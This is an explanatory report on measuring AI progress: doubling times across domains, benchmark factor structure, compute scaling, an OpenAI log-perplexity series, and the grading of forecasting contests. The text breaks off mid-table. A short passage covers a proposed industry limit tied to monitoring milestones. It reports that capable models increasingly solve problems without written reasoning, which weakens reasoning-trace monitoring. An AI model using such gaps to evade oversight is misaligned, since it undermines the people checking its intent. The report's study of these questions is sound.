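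The computer-use estimate is still uncertain because METR had no results for individual OSWorld tasks. It seems to be the latest of its kind, since *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (November 2026) still relies on it.

Cyber tasks have newer data. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the doubling time at 8 months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* adds that the February figure is for 80% reliability and a limit of 2.5 million tokens.

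Token limits have a large effect on measured time horizons. When Lyptus raised its limit from two million tokens to ten million, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That is as much as ten months of progress at the recent rate Lyptus measured, so comparing domains tested with different limits could easily give the wrong answer about which is improving faster.

| Domain | Basis | Period | Doubling time |
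|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Practice AIME problems | Up to 2025 | About 3 months |
| Software | METR's own tasks | Since 2023 | 4.3 months |
| Cyber | AISI's tasks, 80% reliability | Late 2024 to February 2026 | 4.7 months |
| Cyber | Lyptus's tasks, 50% reliability | 2024 to early 2026 | 5.7 months |
| Computer use | OSWorld and WebArena | Up to 2025 | Similar to software |
| Driving | Tesla's driver-assistance system | Up to 2025 | About 20 months |
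| Vision and spatial tasks | No good series | – | – |
| Household robotics | No good series | – | – |

The software figure comes from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which reports 131 days with a 95% confidence interval of 107 to 161. The top four rows differ too little to rank those domains reliably.

Sources disagree about whether AI's cyber ability has jumped. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes the newest models as following a longstanding trend. Epoch AI found that Mythos was a big jump in exploiting vulnerabilities but couldn't tell whether it was ahead of trend in discovering them. A single rate of progress for cyber ability can therefore hide different rates for discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities.

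This scale gives no usable speed of progress for vision because questions about longer videos aren't much harder. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline gives a "horizon" of more than 1,000 minutes, which is a poor measure of what the model can do. Visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI don't give a usable speed either, because METR lacked data on how long people take to solve them.

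There is a figure for how well robots perform, but none for how fast they are improving. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2026 AI Index figure that robots succeed at 12% of real household tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) suggests that the time tasks take humans may not be the right scale for robotics. The closest thing to a long record of physical action comes from Tesla and covers only that company's product. METR analysed it with a different method, based on the time between failures.

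### Does it matter whether a program can check the answer?

The usual explanation for uneven progress is that reinforcement learning works best where answers can be checked automatically. The model attempts a problem many times, a program marks each attempt, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that such marking is often more reliable than human preferences, but that successes may be rare. A batch of 100 attempts has a 63% chance of containing a success if the model solves the problem once in 100 tries, but only a 1% chance if it solves it once in 10,000, so in the second case there is usually nothing to reinforce.

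The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2025), says this kind of practice requires a task that can be restarted, attempted many times and scored automatically. Mathematics and code meet all three conditions. Loading a dishwasher is hard for a robot to restart and slow to repeat, because somebody has to unload the dishes and each attempt takes minutes.

Progress in mathematics and programming sped up when reasoning models arrived. *Think Fast* (2026) measured time horizons for models answering without written reasoning and found doubling times of 246 to 387 days across categories, far longer than METR's 131 days for software. This suggests that reasoning contributed a lot to the faster growth, though the tasks differ and the estimates for each category are noisy. Some of the gains may be smaller than they look. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning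 with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that several celebrated improvements in reasoning shrank when the models compared had equal budgets.

But automatic checking alone isn't enough. A program also scores OSWorld, yet its time horizons were far shorter than those for coding. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* offers another reason, which is that coding agents read and write text, while computer-use agents have to work through pixels and clicks. OSWorld's developers found inaccurate mouse clicks in 75% of the failures they examined. The steady trend on WeirdML V2 is also consistent with this.

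AI can also improve quickly on tasks that are hard to grade automatically. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, after experts had translated the problems into formal language and the systems had run for days. A year later, Gemini Deep Think scored 35 within the human time limit, writing proofs in ordinary language, which a program can't simply compare with an answer key. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work in 44 occupations, professionals do the grading blind. Margondai and colleagues report that performance roughly tripled between the 2024 and 2025 models, but caution that OpenAI ran the test itself and that graders often disagreed.

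These results could mean that training on checkable problems improves other work, or that developers found ways to train on the other work directly. Toner, in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, treats both as open questions, asking how much other work can be graded automatically and how far gains on checkable problems carry over to other work. *RLPR* (2025) tries to extend this kind of training by rewarding a model for reasoning that makes a reference answer more probable. This removes the need for a checking program but still requires a reference answer, which tasks like essay writing don't have.

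Progress on hard-to-check work may look slow partly because of how tests are scored. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* tested whether 12 models could reproduce a published AI experiment, and compared each attempt with a list of 14 requirements. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed when graded pass or fail, but the number of requirements met rose from GPT-3.5 onwards. This is one task with three attempts per model, and a task that can be reduced to 14 requirements is easier to check than, say, choosing a research question. Still, the result suggests that all-or-nothing scoring can hide gradual gains in research work too.

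Differences in available data may also explain why AI improves faster in some domains than in others. The internet contains vast amounts of code and mathematics but very little about how to move a robot's arm. Current evidence can't separate the effect of data from that of checkability, because the same domains tend to have both. Benchmarks also lean towards tasks that are easy to score, as METR also notes. This makes the checkability explanation even harder to test, because most of the domains where it predicts slow progress lack a good series of benchmark results over time.

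### One ability or several

If a single ability determined scores in all these domains, differences in the speed of progress would mostly reflect differences between the tests. Scores do tend to be correlated. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

Shared growth over time could produce much of this correlation. Suppose two abilities each rise by one unit a year, and individual models vary independently around those trends with a standard deviation of 0.5. The correlation between the abilities is 0.92 among models released evenly over six years, but only 0.25 among models released within one year. The longer period gives a higher correlation because newer models tend to be better at both abilities, even though the abilities are no more closely related.

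*One Capability or Many?* (2026) measured this effect with factor analysis, which infers unobserved abilities from the pattern of scores. The main factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that benchmarks had in common, and 59.6% after adjustment for release date. Release date therefore explains some of the main factor but leaves most of it unexplained. Other causes that raise many scores at once, such as better training data, could explain the rest.

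The number of factors also varies between studies. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks, accounting for 75% of total variance. The *ADELE technical blog* lists earlier studies that found either one factor or three, and attributes such conflicts partly to tests that cover too narrow a range of abilities.

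In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham used principal component analysis, which looks for weighted sums of scores that account for as much of the variation between models as possible. Burnham included benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and filled in missing scores using the five most similar cases. The first component gave every benchmark a positive weight and accounted for about half the variance. Filling gaps this way probably makes the data look more orderly than they are, so the true share may be lower.

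The second component separated tests of agents, such as OSWorld and a simulated office, from video questions, visual physics puzzles and FrontierMath Tier 4. Claude models had the five highest scores on it and OpenAI models the five lowest, so Burnham called it "Claudiness". It was only borderline significant when compared with random data. But checkable answers alone don't easily explain it, since programs can mark both coding and mathematics. The simpler explanation is that Anthropic put more work into agents and coding, and this work didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

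*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) used far more models. It compared six possible structures using answers from over 4,000 open models to questions from six benchmarks. The preferred structure was one in which each answer depends on a general factor and a factor specific to its benchmark. The general factor rose strongly and consistently with the number of parameters, so model size is a likely shared cause of performance across the benchmarks. Size also had an additional effect on knowledge on MMLU-Pro, but almost none on the factor specific to GPQA.

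A separate breakdown of the variation in scores attributed 43% to differences between benchmarks, 9% to who submitted the model, and 4% to the model's architecture. None of these figures is the share due to general ability. The preferred structure predicted unseen answers barely better than one with six unrelated factors, with an average error of 0.21 compared with 0.22. Many of the entries were variants of a few base models, and none was a closed frontier system.

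Predicting scores on new tasks is a stricter test than explaining variance. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) tested 65 AI models on 163 tasks and then predicted scores on 112 held-out tasks. A statistical model with a general factor and several others predicted scores to within 7 percentage points from 16 answers, and did better than one with a single ability. However, the main analysis left out reasoning models, the ones whose performance seems to have diverged across domains.

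Adding people makes a single scale even harder to defend. Most people do nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI's puzzles and close to chance on GPQA, while many AI models show the reverse. A Bayesian extension of the ECI from 2026 therefore gives each test-taker four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄, and each benchmark four weights:

score = f + (1 − f) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

Here f is the chance floor and d is the difficulty. Because the terms are added together, strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The four abilities that emerged were abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work, and performance on older question-and-answer tests. In late August 2026, the best models scored above every human group on science, but human experts still led on puzzles.

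The extension predicted left-out scores much better than a one-dimensional version, though its developers don't report how much of the variance it explains. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, and repeated runs found different abilities until the developers assumed that experts are at least as good as average people at everything and that new releases usually improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. The four axes are plausible, but different assumptions might well have produced others.

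Burnham describes two scenarios that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In one, developers can raise only a single deep ability, and every skill improves with it. In the other, they work on each skill separately because customers want them all. Training a model further on mathematics alone, then testing it on coding, writing and computer use, could help distinguish the two. If those scores barely changed, the speed of progress in each domain would depend mainly on how much effort developers put into it.

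## Relating benchmark scores to training compute

Outsiders can't easily observe how much effort developers put into each skill, but they can try to estimate training compute. More compute lowers a model's average error in predicting the next token, smoothly and with diminishing returns. The lower error in turn raises benchmark scores along an S-curve.

A common equation for the first step is

L = E + A × F<sup>−a</sup>

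where L is the prediction error and F is the training compute. E is a floor that no amount of training can get below, because text is partly unpredictable. Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same share of the error above the floor. In this invented example, the floor is 0.60 and that share is 21%. Each drop of 0.01 in the error adds 0.3 to the log-odds of the benchmark score.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Prediction error | Benchmark score |
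|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>22</sup> | 1.00 | 1% |
| 10<sup>23</sup> | 0.92 | 12% |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 0.85 | 48% |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 0.80 | 82% |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 0.76 | 94% |

As training compute grows, the prediction error falls by a little less each time, while the benchmark score follows an S-curve. Experiments by Du and colleagues support the link between error and score, since scores on several tests began to climb at the same prediction error regardless of model size.

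In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?*, Owen (2024) measured how well compute alone predicts scores. He used eleven model architectures whose training compute spanned five orders of magnitude, fitted curves to the smaller models and predicted the scores of models with ten times as much compute. The predictions were off by about 6 percentage points for the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult language tasks, and by about 18 points for individual BIG-Bench tasks. In the invented example, ten times the compute adds over 30 points in the steep part of the curve, so an error of 18 points would make a forecast for a single task nearly useless.

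Average scores are easier to predict than scores on individual tasks because overestimates on some tasks cancel underestimates on others. Ho and colleagues also cite Owen's finding that prediction is especially hard before scores start to rise steeply.

In *Observational Scaling Laws*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) avoided the cost of training models of many sizes by using about 100 public ones. They reduced each model's benchmark scores to a few underlying abilities. Within a family of models, these abilities rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute, and families differed mainly in how efficiently they turned compute into ability. The researchers then fitted S-curves relating the abilities to scores on harder tasks, and could predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from its scores on simpler tests. Both studies predate the first reasoning models.

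### What ten times the compute adds

Ho and colleagues apply the same idea to C, the capability that they infer from many benchmarks together:

C = k × ln(F) + b

The constant k is the gain in capability from a given proportional increase in compute. The term b covers everything that makes a model more capable at the same compute, such as better algorithms and data.

The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's open LLaMA models. Models in the same family share a training recipe, so b should be constant within each family, and the slope of C against ln(F) gives k. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute raises C by 0.168 × ln(10), or 0.39 units. That is about 9 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about eight months of progress at the frontier's recent pace.

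Each slope is estimated from only four models, and the slopes differ across the three families. The fourth column of the table gives the increase in compute that would have produced the 1.05-unit gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 if b had stayed the same.

| Family | k | Gain from ten times the compute | Compute increase equal to the gap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 | Yearly fall in compute needed for a given capability |
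|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.41 | 340-fold | 5-fold (2 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 190-fold | 4-fold (1 to 10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 6,300-fold | 20-fold (7 to 50) |

The last column comes from the growth of b among frontier models. With the average k, b rises by 0.297 units a year, so the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year. With a lower k, the same increase in compute adds less capability, so better methods must account for more of the progress. Frontier capability grew by 0.55 units a year overall. Better methods account for roughly half of that growth with the k from LLaMA 2, and nearly three quarters with the k from LLaMA 3.1.

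Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but can't explain it. Distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's output, would flatten the slope by making the small models unusually good for their compute. But as far as they know, Meta didn't distill the smaller LLaMA 3.1 models, so they kept the family in the average.

The yearly saving also depends on which models are used to track b. It is 6-fold with the most capable models at each date, but 9-fold with the models that use the best methods. The equation also assumes that k is the same at every scale. If new methods help large models more than small ones, a k estimated from LLaMA models may be wrong for the much larger frontier systems.

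### Why the link weakens between generations

Leading developers no longer publish the training compute of their best models, so outsiders have to estimate it. Even with exact figures, the effects of compute and better methods would be hard to separate, because compute grows while methods improve. Suppose training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, which adds 0.25 units of capability if k is 0.168, and better methods add another 0.30. An analyst who plots capability against compute and ignores release dates gets a slope of 0.55 / ln(4.5), or 0.37, more than twice the true k. Ten times the compute then seems to add 0.84 units, when it actually adds 0.39.

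Training after the main run, and extra computing while a model answers, have further weakened the link between training compute and benchmark scores. GPT-5 scores 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' capability scale, and GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier, scores 2.09. With k at 0.168, a gap of that size would normally take 28 times as much training compute, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5.

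### OpenAI's log-perplexity series

A developer can also measure prediction error directly, without knowing how much compute produced it. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reveals this error for the company's models since GPT-3.5. The measure is log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. For each token in a text, take the probability that the model gave to it, take the negative natural logarithm, and average the results:

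log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ ln p(xᵢ | all earlier tokens)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 37% would score about 0.99, and one that gave every correct token 47% would score about 0.76.

The test text is part of OpenAI's own code, which the company keeps out of training. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes it as a fixed snapshot. Pachocki chose it because OpenAI relies most on results on this text to judge its pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. He warns that code is a poor guide to the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of the data they were trained on.

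The essay's text gives approximate values for only three models. The fuller list below comes from *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案 指標「パープレキシティ」の社内値を公開* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, and agrees with those three values. The last column adds capability scores from Ho and colleagues, using the high-effort setting for reasoning models.

| Date | Model | Log-perplexity | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
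| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 0.986 | – |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 0.913 | 1.60 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.909 | – |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 | 1.77 and 2.28 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.09 |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.902 | 2.51 (o3) |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 and 5.1 | 0.893 | 2.65 (GPT-5) |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 0.888 | – |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex and 5.4 | 0.871 | – |
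| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.848 | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.828 | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.783 | – |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | – |
| November 2026 | Unnamed internal model | 0.732 | – |

Log-perplexity fell by only 0.025 in the 33 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, while benchmark scores rose sharply. On the practice AIME problems, for example, the record rose from 1% for GPT-4 to 91% for GPT-5.

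Most of that rise came from what OpenAI did after pretraining. GPT-4o and o1 have the same value in the list, which suggests that their base models are the same or equally good, yet o1 is 0.51 units more capable. The equation above gives the same gain for a 21-fold increase in training compute. thezvi also concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning.

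GPT-4.5 had the lowest log-perplexity of any OpenAI model until early 2026, as expected from its large training run. More training compute therefore seems to have reduced prediction error. But o3 and GPT-5 scored far higher on benchmarks than GPT-4.5 despite predicting code slightly worse, so lower prediction error did not correspond to higher benchmark scores.

In the 11 months after GPT-5.2, log-perplexity fell by 0.127, about 15 times the earlier yearly pace. By that measure alone, OpenAI's progress nearly stopped for almost three years and then became very fast. The Epoch Capabilities Index has no matching break, and its record kept rising by about 15 points a year up to June 2026. The index may have risen steadily because better pretraining took over just as the first large gains from reasoning were running out, but the two series alone can't confirm this.

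OpenAI attributes the 2026 drop mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automated research. Raschka would like to see the same values plotted against training FLOP. Without that plot, outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from more compute and how much from better methods.

### How far to trust the series

Log-perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. According to thezvi, there is some concern that OpenAI's values may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token would carry more information and be harder to predict. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then equal 0.859 with the old tokenizer, an improvement of 0.054 over GPT-4 instead of 0.009, and part of the flat stretch would be an artefact of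 the tokenizer change.

Taylor and McCoy's *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* describes such differences between tokenizers as systematic. One remedy is to divide the total error by the number of bytes in the text, which is the same for every tokenizer. According to thezvi, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests this for comparisons between companies. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base uses OpenAI's tokenizer, and Microsoft ran the model on the same test code with OpenAI's permission. It scored 0.819, close to GPT-5.6 Sol. So a fair comparison between developers is possible, but this one required access to a rival's private test.

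The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the whole curve is a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. The 2026 drop may also overstate general progress because the test uses OpenAI's code. Raschka says developers adjust the share of code in the training mix, among other things, to improve pretraining. A model trained on more code should predict OpenAI's code better without necessarily improving at law or medicine.

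A low perplexity also doesn't guarantee correct answers, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out, according to PYMNTS. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the model with the lowest perplexity is not always the most accurate. Suppose model A gives the correct token 90% probability on two questions and 1% on a third, while model B always gives 45% to the correct token and 50% to a wrong one. A gets two of the three right and B gets none, but A's log-perplexity is 1.61 and B's is 0.80, because A gave the correct token so little probability on the third question.

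OpenAI acknowledges four limits of log-perplexity as a measure. Developers use different test sets and training data, which makes their results hard to compare. Log-perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. The measure leaves out advances made after pretraining, including step-by-step reasoning. Nobody knows its lowest possible value, which depends on how much of the code no model could predict.

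The size of a gain is hard to judge because the floor is unknown. Going from 0.76 to 0.74 removes 8% of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.50, but a third if it is 0.70. Pachocki expects progress to look slower near the floor, even though each small gain there would bring a larger increase in ability.

### Using log-perplexity as a shared limit

Pachocki argues that log-perplexity will remain informative as benchmarks are replaced, because new abilities arise mainly from better pretraining and later training draws them out. He links a log-perplexity of about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) to fluent conversation and about 0.91 (GPT-4) to productive step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year, and he says groundbreaking results began once it switched to a model at about 0.76. He expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't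 know what they will be.

These links are weaker evidence than they look. Pachocki accepts that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which values. thezvi asks how much of the correlation exists only because everything about the models improves over time. The 0.76 model may also have had better training after pretraining, so its mathematical results can't be attributed to prediction error alone.

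On this basis, OpenAI's essay proposes that developers agree on how to evaluate models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range, and how to test the safety arguments for them, before anyone uses one. It also proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI had reported earlier that month that models with lower perplexity can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes monitoring their written reasoning less useful.

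The internal model, at 0.732, is only 0.032 above the upper end of the range, a smaller gap than the drop from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra in two months. But PYMNTS notes that Pachocki set no first limit or date. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal also doesn't settle what the milestone is, how to measure it or who would verify it.

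A developer that finds a more efficient training method can build a better model without exceeding a cap on training compute, but the improvement would show up in the model's log-perplexity, so a perplexity limit could catch it. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking in a personal capacity and quoted by thezvi, prefers perplexity to compute for this reason. Developers could still get around a perplexity limit by improving models after pretraining. OpenAI got from GPT-4o to o1 with no recorded change in log-perplexity, so a perplexity limit alone would not have restrained one of the largest gains in the series.

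## Forecasting benchmark scores and grading the forecasts

Forecast errors are a better guide to how predictable AI progress is than curves fitted to old scores, because forecasters make their predictions before the results exist. An analyst fitting a curve already knows how the series turned out. Since 2021, several contests have recorded forecasts from experts, experienced forecasters and the public.

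### The contests

In August 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June in each of the next four years. The benchmarks were MATH (competition problems), MMLU, a video test called Something Something v2, and a version of CIFAR-10 with images altered to fool the model. Between 60 and 70 people made forecasts on Hypermind, a forecasting platform, for prizes of $5,000 per benchmark. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) grades the second year's forecasts, along with Steinhardt's own and those of Metaculus, a website that combines public predictions.

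The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 had 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI and climate, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. They answered 172 questions and tried to persuade one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* grades the forecasts on the first 38 questions to be settled.

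The AI 2025 survey, run by the website AI Digest, had 421 respondents, most of them early in their AI careers. It was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, and OpenAI announced o3 partway through. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results. A 2026 edition followed, but its forecasts can't be graded until the year ends.

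*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of computer scientists, economists and technologists, as well as superforecasters and the public. One question covered the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected AI to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

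In this table, a positive error means the outcome was higher than the forecast. RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, uses its own scale, where 1 is a human expert's result.

| Benchmark and deadline | Forecasters | Median forecast | Outcome | Error in points | Error in log-odds | Did the interval contain the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | Hypermind | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | +1.94 | No (90% interval) |
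| MMLU, June 2022 | Hypermind | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | +0.45 | No (90% interval) |
| Altered CIFAR-10, June 2022 | Hypermind | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | −0.18 | Yes (90% interval) |
| Something Something v2, June 2022 | Hypermind | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | +0.12 | Yes (90% interval) |
| MATH, June 2023 | Metaculus | 76.3% | 69.6% | −6.7 | −0.34 | Just outside the middle half, 70.7–79.5% |
| MMLU, June 2023 | Hypermind | 72.5% | 86.4% | +13.9 | +0.88 | No, far outside |
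| RE-Bench, end of 2025 | AI 2025 survey | 1.1 | 1.13 | – | – | For 87% of respondents (80% intervals) |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | AI 2025 survey | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 | −0.55 | For 87% |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | AI 2025 survey | 62% | 82% | +20.0 | +1.03 | For 70% |
| OSWorld, end of 2025 | AI 2025 survey | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 | +0.57 | For 86% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | AI 2025 survey | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 | +0.03 | For 77% |
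| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard), 2026 | LEAP experts | 14% | At least 33% | At least +19 | At least +1.11 | – |

### One error on two scales

The largest error is the one for MATH in June 2022. In log-odds, it is

ln(0.503 / 0.497) − ln(0.127 / 0.873) = 0.01 + 1.93 = 1.94

The best score when the contest began was 6.9%. Forecasters expected it to rise by 5.8 percentage points, but it rose by 43.4, more than seven times as much. In log-odds, they expected a rise of 0.67 and the actual rise was 2.61, about four times as much.

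The choice of scale also changes how the other errors compare. The overestimate for SWE-bench Verified, the software repair test, is much smaller in points than the underestimate for OSWorld, the computer-use test. The two errors are almost the same size in log-odds, because a one-point difference near the top of the scale is a larger difference in log-odds than one near the middle.

Neither scale measures how much luck affected the MATH result. The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google model specialised in mathematics, and Google published it on the day of the deadline. The best earlier score was about 7%, so if the deadline had been one day earlier, the same forecast would have been almost 6 points too high.

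### Were the forecasts too low?

Underestimates in the table are more common and larger than overestimates. All six errors of ten points or more are underestimates, while the three overestimates are between about 4 and 7 points. However, the twelve forecasts are not independent, since five come from Hypermind and five from one survey.

The average size of the log-odds errors fell only from 0.67 in the first Hypermind contest to 0.54 in the AI 2025 survey, even though two of the survey's forecasts were almost exactly right and none missed by as much as the contest's MATH forecast.

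A change of tester also helped make the FrontierMath forecast exactly right. Respondents saw a score of 24% for o3, which was OpenAI's own result. Epoch AI, whose tests settled the question, gave o3 at most 18.7%. Respondents who started from 24% and forecast 40% expected a gain of 16 points, but the gain on Epoch's tests was 22 points. They started too high and underestimated progress, and the two errors nearly cancelled.

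Other evidence on bias is mixed. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, graded forecasts that the funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. If forecasts are unbiased and their intervals have the right width, 10% of outcomes should fall in each tenth of the forecast distribution. The outcomes were consistent with that pattern, so the tournament as a whole showed no sign of bias. However, pooling the results can hide opposite errors on different kinds of question, and the graded forecasts dated from when the questions closed, when forecasters knew the most.

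The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in the survey of April and May 2026, LEAP's experts and superforecasters expected a greater impact from AI than they had nine months earlier. This is consistent with earlier forecasts having been too low, though even unbiased forecasters revise their views after surprising news. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* similarly describes its author's mid-January forecast of time horizons, which already looked clearly too conservative by early March.

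### Why some forecasts were too high

Respondents who overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified sensibly argued that the tasks suited reasoning models, that developers were working hard to raise their scores, and that o3's 72% put the benchmark on the steep part of its S-curve. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions explained the shortfall, because separate analyses had put the error rate at 5–10%. But in its February 2026 audit, OpenAI found flawed tests in at least 16% of the problems. A forecast of 88% probably allowed too little for errors in the benchmark, even though some systems can pass flawed tests and models had collectively solved 87% of the problems.

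In Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, the median forecast of 76.3% for 2023 was too high. The winning score was 69.6%, from a version of GPT-4 trained further on mathematics. The same researchers had a method that added about 10 points, but it used data that the contest rules excluded. If the rules had allowed it, the outcome would have been about 80%, and the median forecast would have been too low.

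AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research within a few years, made larger overestimates. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, a self-assessment, divides actual progress by predicted progress, so a value of 0.5 means that progress was half as fast as predicted. The main averages were 0.58 to 0.66. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84, but the self-assessment describes this as a worse indicator.

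### Narrow intervals, new methods and unreported scores

Hypermind's intervals were too narrow in 2022. Two of the four outcomes fell outside the 90% intervals. If the intervals had been the right width and the questions independent, two or more misses would have had a probability of

1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ = 5%

Better language models raised scores on both MATH and MMLU, so the questions were not independent and the true probability is higher. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a forecast could be. But Steinhardt commissioned another forecast, without that limit, from a group called Samotsvety, and 50.3% was around the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026, four years later.

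The benchmark forecasts in the 2025 survey don't show the same overconfidence. Across five benchmarks, 81% of the 80% intervals contained the outcome. Only about two in five respondents gave intervals, though, and they may have been the more careful ones. Forecasts of three AI companies' combined revenue were less well calibrated, with only 58% of intervals containing the outcome.

New methods caused the largest forecasting errors. Before Minerva, the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 5% chance that the MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024. They raised their forecasts after seeing Minerva's result. In the AI 2025 survey, the median FrontierMath forecast made before OpenAI announced o3 was around 30% below the eventual score, while the median made afterwards was around 10% too high. Forecasters can therefore overestimate progress after a breakthrough if they expect another one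 just as large.

Listing possible improvements helps forecasters, but the list is never complete. In July 2022, Steinhardt wrote down what might raise the MATH score over the next year and by how much. He expected only some of these improvements to happen, but most did. He left out that larger models would also be trained on more text. He also forgot that a new record-holder might be worse than the previous one in some respects. The new one had far less specialised mathematical training than Minerva, the previous record-holder. His forecasts were still good, with the outcomes at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU.

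Forecasters also have to predict which tests people will run and which scores they will publish. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, many respondents thought developers would avoid reporting high scores to avoid scrutiny, which probably contributed to the 20-point underestimate. On MMLU, several techniques looked likely to beat GPT-4's result in 2023, but nobody had formally documented their scores on the test, so they couldn't affect the outcome. The 2025 result on RE-Bench came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and newer models might have scored higher if someone had tested them. The table contains only published scores, so it can't show how common such gaps are.

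### Experts, superforecasters and the public

The 2022 tournament allows the most direct comparison between groups. These are the probabilities that each group gave to AI results that later happened. (QuALITY tests the understanding of long passages.)

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
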